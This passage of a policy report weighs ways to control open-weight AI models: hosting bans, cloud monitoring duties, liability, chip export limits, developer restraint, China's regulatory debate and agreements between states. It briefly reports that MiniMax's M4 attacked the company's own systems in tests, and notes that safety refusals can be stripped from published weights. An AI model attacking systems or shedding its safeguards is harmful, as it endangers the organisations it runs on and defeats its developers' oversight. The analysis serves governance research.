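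Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive because people don't read model weights to learn what their author thinks. But judges might still protect researchers who share weights to study them. A government could lower the legal risk by regulating companies that run a dangerous model as a service and leaving publication of the weights alone, but it would then give up control over downloads.

The remaining objection is that a ban would remove useful models along with dangerous ones. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems. Such cases support the point about defenders in the industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published. They are a good reason to let security teams keep a restricted model, but they don't show that every business needs one.

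In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the technology it depends on. A ban in one country could affect the sovereignty of many others. Few countries can train a frontier model, and Gomes argues that downloading weights is one of the main ways the rest can build their own capacity. If an American order removed a model from the largest hosting sites, users in Brazil or Kenya would lose access to it there even though their governments had not banned it. They could turn to Chinese sites, which would weaken the ban and increase their dependence on China.

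### Duties on cloud companies

A cloud company that runs the model for the customer can log requests, filter answers and suspend accounts. One that only rents out a machine on which the customer installs the weights normally knows who is paying and how heavily the machine is used, but not what the customer asks the model. A duty to identify customers is therefore practical for both kinds of company, but a duty to monitor requests is practical only for the first.

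Cloud companies already add their own controls. Ansari reports that Google keeps prompts and answers for 60 days when its cloud customers use certain advanced Anthropic models, regardless of Anthropic's own practice. Google also scans images sent to those models for suspected child abuse. A government could require similar controls for open-weight models, where the host may be the only company able to apply any. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also says that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act.

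Such duties would cover much of the use by businesses and casual users, but criminals can look for a more lenient host. Suppose that 30 hosts around the world each have a 90% chance of refusing a particular criminal, independently of one another. The chance that all 30 refuse is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the criminal has about a 96% chance of finding one that accepts. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one country's strict hosts do little to stop a person willing to shop around. Large operations are easier to stop because fewer hosts have enough capacity for them.

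Some networks split each request among many people's machines, which may be in several countries, so there is no central host. Monitoring also reduces people's privacy. Ansari considers it legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and finds it unresolved whether existing privacy law allows enough monitoring for effective enforcement. A requirement to identify customers and keep basic usage records would intrude less than a requirement to store every conversation, but it would also detect less.

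### Liability, disclosure and procurement

Rules for deployers can mostly still be enforced, because a bank or hospital has premises and money in the country. Gomes notes that the EU's revised product liability law can make a company liable for harm caused by a modified model it deploys. The company then has a reason to test the model before using it, wherever the model came from.

How well liability rules work depends heavily on what a victim has to prove. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach for generative AI software. Under such a rule, harm alone does not make a provider liable. If a country applied the same standard to deployers of foreign models, a hospital that had tested a model carefully might owe nothing even if the foreign developer had been careless,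 and the patient might have nobody they could practically sue. Liability without fault would make the hospital responsible anyway, but some hospitals would then avoid useful models.

The Trump administration has considered both liability and disclosure. Lawfare describes reports of an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The milder disclosure plan reported in November 2026 would let the regulator see companies' use of Chinese models. It would not change the models, but it might discourage their use where customers or investors object.

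A disclosure rule based on nationality misses American open-weight models whose safeguards have been removed. It also relies on companies knowing which models their suppliers use, which Cursor's first Composer 2 customers did not. The company that builds a product usually knows its base model, so a rule requiring every supplier to name that model to its customers would work better, though criminals would not comply.

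A procurement ban is easier to impose because a government only has to change its own purchasing and security rules. In February 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from federal government systems. Such a ban protects government data and can influence suppliers that want public contracts. But an agency that bans an app may still buy software that contains the same model, so its contracts have to cover components too. The US government's use of an Alibaba model on a public website suggests that agencies do not always check for this. Companies and individuals that sell nothing to the government can ignore the ban.

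### Limits on chips

If export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, as Khawam argues, advanced chips are the most obvious one, because few factories can make them and training a frontier model takes thousands. Limiting chips doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded, but it can delay the next model.

According to Just Security, controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI. China's remaining disadvantage may be large. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. They also report his estimate that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. But Liang was asking the investors for money, which gave him reason to stress the shortage, and two years is much longer than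 the lags evaluators have measured between finished models.

Smuggling weakens the limits. Gomes describes an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, more than twice the 2,048 similar chips DeepSeek said it used to train V3. One network can therefore matter to a mid-sized developer, but it would not meet the needs of a company that wants hundreds of thousands of chips.

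Chip limits may also encourage open release. A developer needs many chips to serve a closed model worldwide, but if it publishes the weights, users supply their own computing power. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists a shortage of chips among the reasons Chinese start-ups publish their weights, and Cheung and Wang consider it central to Beijing's strategy. If they are right, a control that slows Chinese developers also pushes them towards the kind of release that other countries find hardest to regulate. The shortage is probably not the only cause. A Z.ai executive told an interviewer that the company changed its mind about openness after seeing how famous DeepSeek had become, and that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's online service.

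Gomes proposes building controls into chips. Such a chip could prove what it had run or where it was, and could limit large unapproved jobs. This is the only proposal here that might reach a model on a private server, but it is a long way off. Ansari estimates that hardware certificates for each answer need roughly five to ten years of research. Chips already in use would lack the controls, and manufacturers outside the scheme could sell chips without them. Gomes also acknowledges that the scheme has to protect civil liberties.

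### Stronger defences

A government can protect likely targets without finding the attacker or the model. If a bank installs a security update, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw it fixes, whether they use DeepSeek, Grok or no AI at all. In the 2026 attacks, South Korea's financial regulator could do little about the foreign suppliers, but it could inspect the firms at risk.

The practical limit is how quickly users can install repairs. Releasing a repair can briefly increase the danger, as the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed, because attackers can work from it before users install it. Browsers can update themselves within days, while a hospital or water company may need months to test and install a change. Public money is likely to achieve most at organisations that provide essential services and cannot afford good security staff.

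Human bodies can't be patched like software, so defence against biological misuse needs other controls. Governments can require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders, since a model may supply the instructions but the user still needs the material. Other harms have no such bottleneck. For example, someone making a fake sexual image of a classmate needs only a photograph besides the model.

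Researchers can count the faults that defenders repair but not the attacks those repairs prevented, so the evidence for this control is indirect. The mechanism is simple, though, and doesn't depend on foreign cooperation.

### Restraint by foreign developers

A foreign developer can decide what goes into its model's weights and when to publish them, a power that regulators in other countries lack. Several Chinese developers began using it in 2026.

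Z.ai waited two weeks before it published GLM-5.3's weights. During such a delay, a developer can warn software makers and watch how its customers use the model. Two weeks is long enough to distribute a browser update but far too short to repair a country's water plants. The delay may have been partly commercial, since paying subscribers had also received GLM-5.2 early.

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept more than four fifths of the improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%. The share of tasks it failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker with a single attempt than for one who could try repeatedly.

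The method should last longer than a trained refusal, because removing a refusal does not give a model knowledge it never had. But general programming skill is also useful for hacking, which may explain why the score fell so little. Someone with enough data and computing power could also teach the model the missing material later.

Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that in December MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public version of its M4 model and will offer them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. In the company's tests, M4 had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and attacked MiniMax's own systems. DeepSeek published a policy that sets stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. Ma writes for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper,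 and relies on the companies' own accounts. Outsiders could check part of MiniMax's claim by testing whether a small amount of further training restores the missing capabilities.

Such restraint covers everyone who would have downloaded the model, including people no regulator could find. It works only while every capable developer takes part. If Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax all withhold a capability and a fourth developer publishes it, users choose the fourth model. Companies can also easily keep such a promise until it requires them to give up a successful launch.

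### China's debate on open release

Webster has no doubt that Beijing could prevent the country's developers from publishing weights if it wanted to, so it evidently did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability", which Webster takes as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance them.

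Beijing has several reasons to favour open release. Published weights make up for scarce computing power, let Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to popular models, and let the army, banks and ministries run AI offline on secret data. They also win China goodwill abroad. In July China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, and Cheung and Wang describe access to models as the main thing it offers developing countries. A Z.ai engineer told them that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, since few people have the computers to run them at a threatening scale.

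Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to turn against open models because dissidents could use them, as foreign observers often expect, since the state already watches the platforms dissidents would have to use to reach the public. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could turn it against them. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that some analysts were already warning in July of a shift as Chinese models approached the frontier.

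At a court roundtable in May, the Chinese legal scholar Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested a tiered system in which developers would have to register even basic models. Huang Li, another Chinese legal scholar, proposed a list of forbidden releases, including models whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read strictly, the last category would cover GLM-5.3. In Europe, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also proposes tiers, with options between fully open and fully closed release.

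The debate led to a draft regulation in October, when the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities. Companies would have to register specified exports in advance until the ministries finish the list. The reach of the controls will depend largely on whether the final version covers general models that can write malicious code or only tools built for that purpose.

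The draft does not mean that Beijing has turned against open models. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a state-affiliated account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models and license them abroad. The same account said the controls would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

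That exception matters to other countries' regulators because, if China kept its most dangerous weights at home but sold access to the models, misuse would pass through a company that could log it and close accounts. A foreign government could try to block the connection or the payments, but it would need the company's cooperation to see the logs.

### Agreements between states

Each government can enforce rules on its own developers, so an agreement between governments could close many of the gaps that single countries leave. The United States and China would be the most important parties. According to 2025 figures cited by Gomes, the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China has about 15%. An agreement between them could cover most future frontier models, but not the weights that people already have.

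MacCarthy thinks cooperation with China is feasible if it stays narrow and technical, and he points to existing police work against child abuse networks and online scams. He wanted the two governments to start with the AI safety talks planned for September 2026. In his view, the United States would have more leverage if every model had to meet its safety rules to enter the American market, and by exempting open models it has given up something it could have traded.

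He may overestimate that leverage. Market access matters to a company that sells an online service to Americans, but much less to one that gives its model weights away. Other disputes also make cooperation harder. On 21 October China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). If the United States threatens sanctions and asks for cooperation in the same month, it should expect China to link the two.

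So far, governments have agreed on principles more than on duties. According to the analysis firm theCUBE Research, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the United States, endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance" in the Chengdu Statement of July 2026. An enforceable agreement would have to specify which tests a developer must run, which results would bar it from releasing the model's weights, and who checks.

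Ansari thinks international agreements have an advantage over domestic law in verification. Proof from secure hardware, signed records of an agent's actions and reports of capability tests are more useful if several countries trust the same body to verify them. Ansari's model is the anti-money-laundering system, which requires banks in more than 200 jurisdictions to check customers and report suspicious payments. That system took over thirty years to build and has not stopped money laundering. AI regulators would start with fewer companies to supervise, but copying model weights is much easier than moving cash.

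Gomes proposes an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Nuclear inspectors can look for scarce material and large plants, and AI inspectors could likewise examine the data centres that train frontier models. But they could not inspect every computer that might hold a copy of a trained model, so an agreement would have to take effect before the model is published.

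### Whom each control affects

The strengths in this table are rough judgements, and the last column shows what evidence exists.

| Control | Ordinary users | Companies | Malicious actors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | Moderate; puts off casual users | Strong | Weak; private copies and foreign sites remain | Measured for pirate films, not for AI models |
| Duties on cloud companies | Strong for hosted models, none for private machines | Strong | Moderate for large operations, weak for small ones | Products exist; effect on misuse untested |
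| Liability and disclosure for deployers | Protects customers, not people who run their own models | Strong | None | Judgement |
| Procurement bans | Almost none | Strong for government suppliers | None | Judgement |
| Limits on chips | Little direct effect | Slows foreign developers and large hosts | Weak for single attacks | Smuggling documented; size of the delay disputed |
| Stronger defences | Protects them as possible victims | Protects them as possible victims | Moderate, whichever model they use | Repairs counted; attacks prevented unknown |
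| Restraint by foreign developers or China | Moderate; safer or later models | Moderate; safer or later models | Moderate until someone else publishes | One reported test score for Kimi K3.1 Pro; otherwise judgement |
| Agreements between states | Potentially strong for future models | Potentially strong | Potentially moderate; old weights remain | Judgement and comparison with money laundering |
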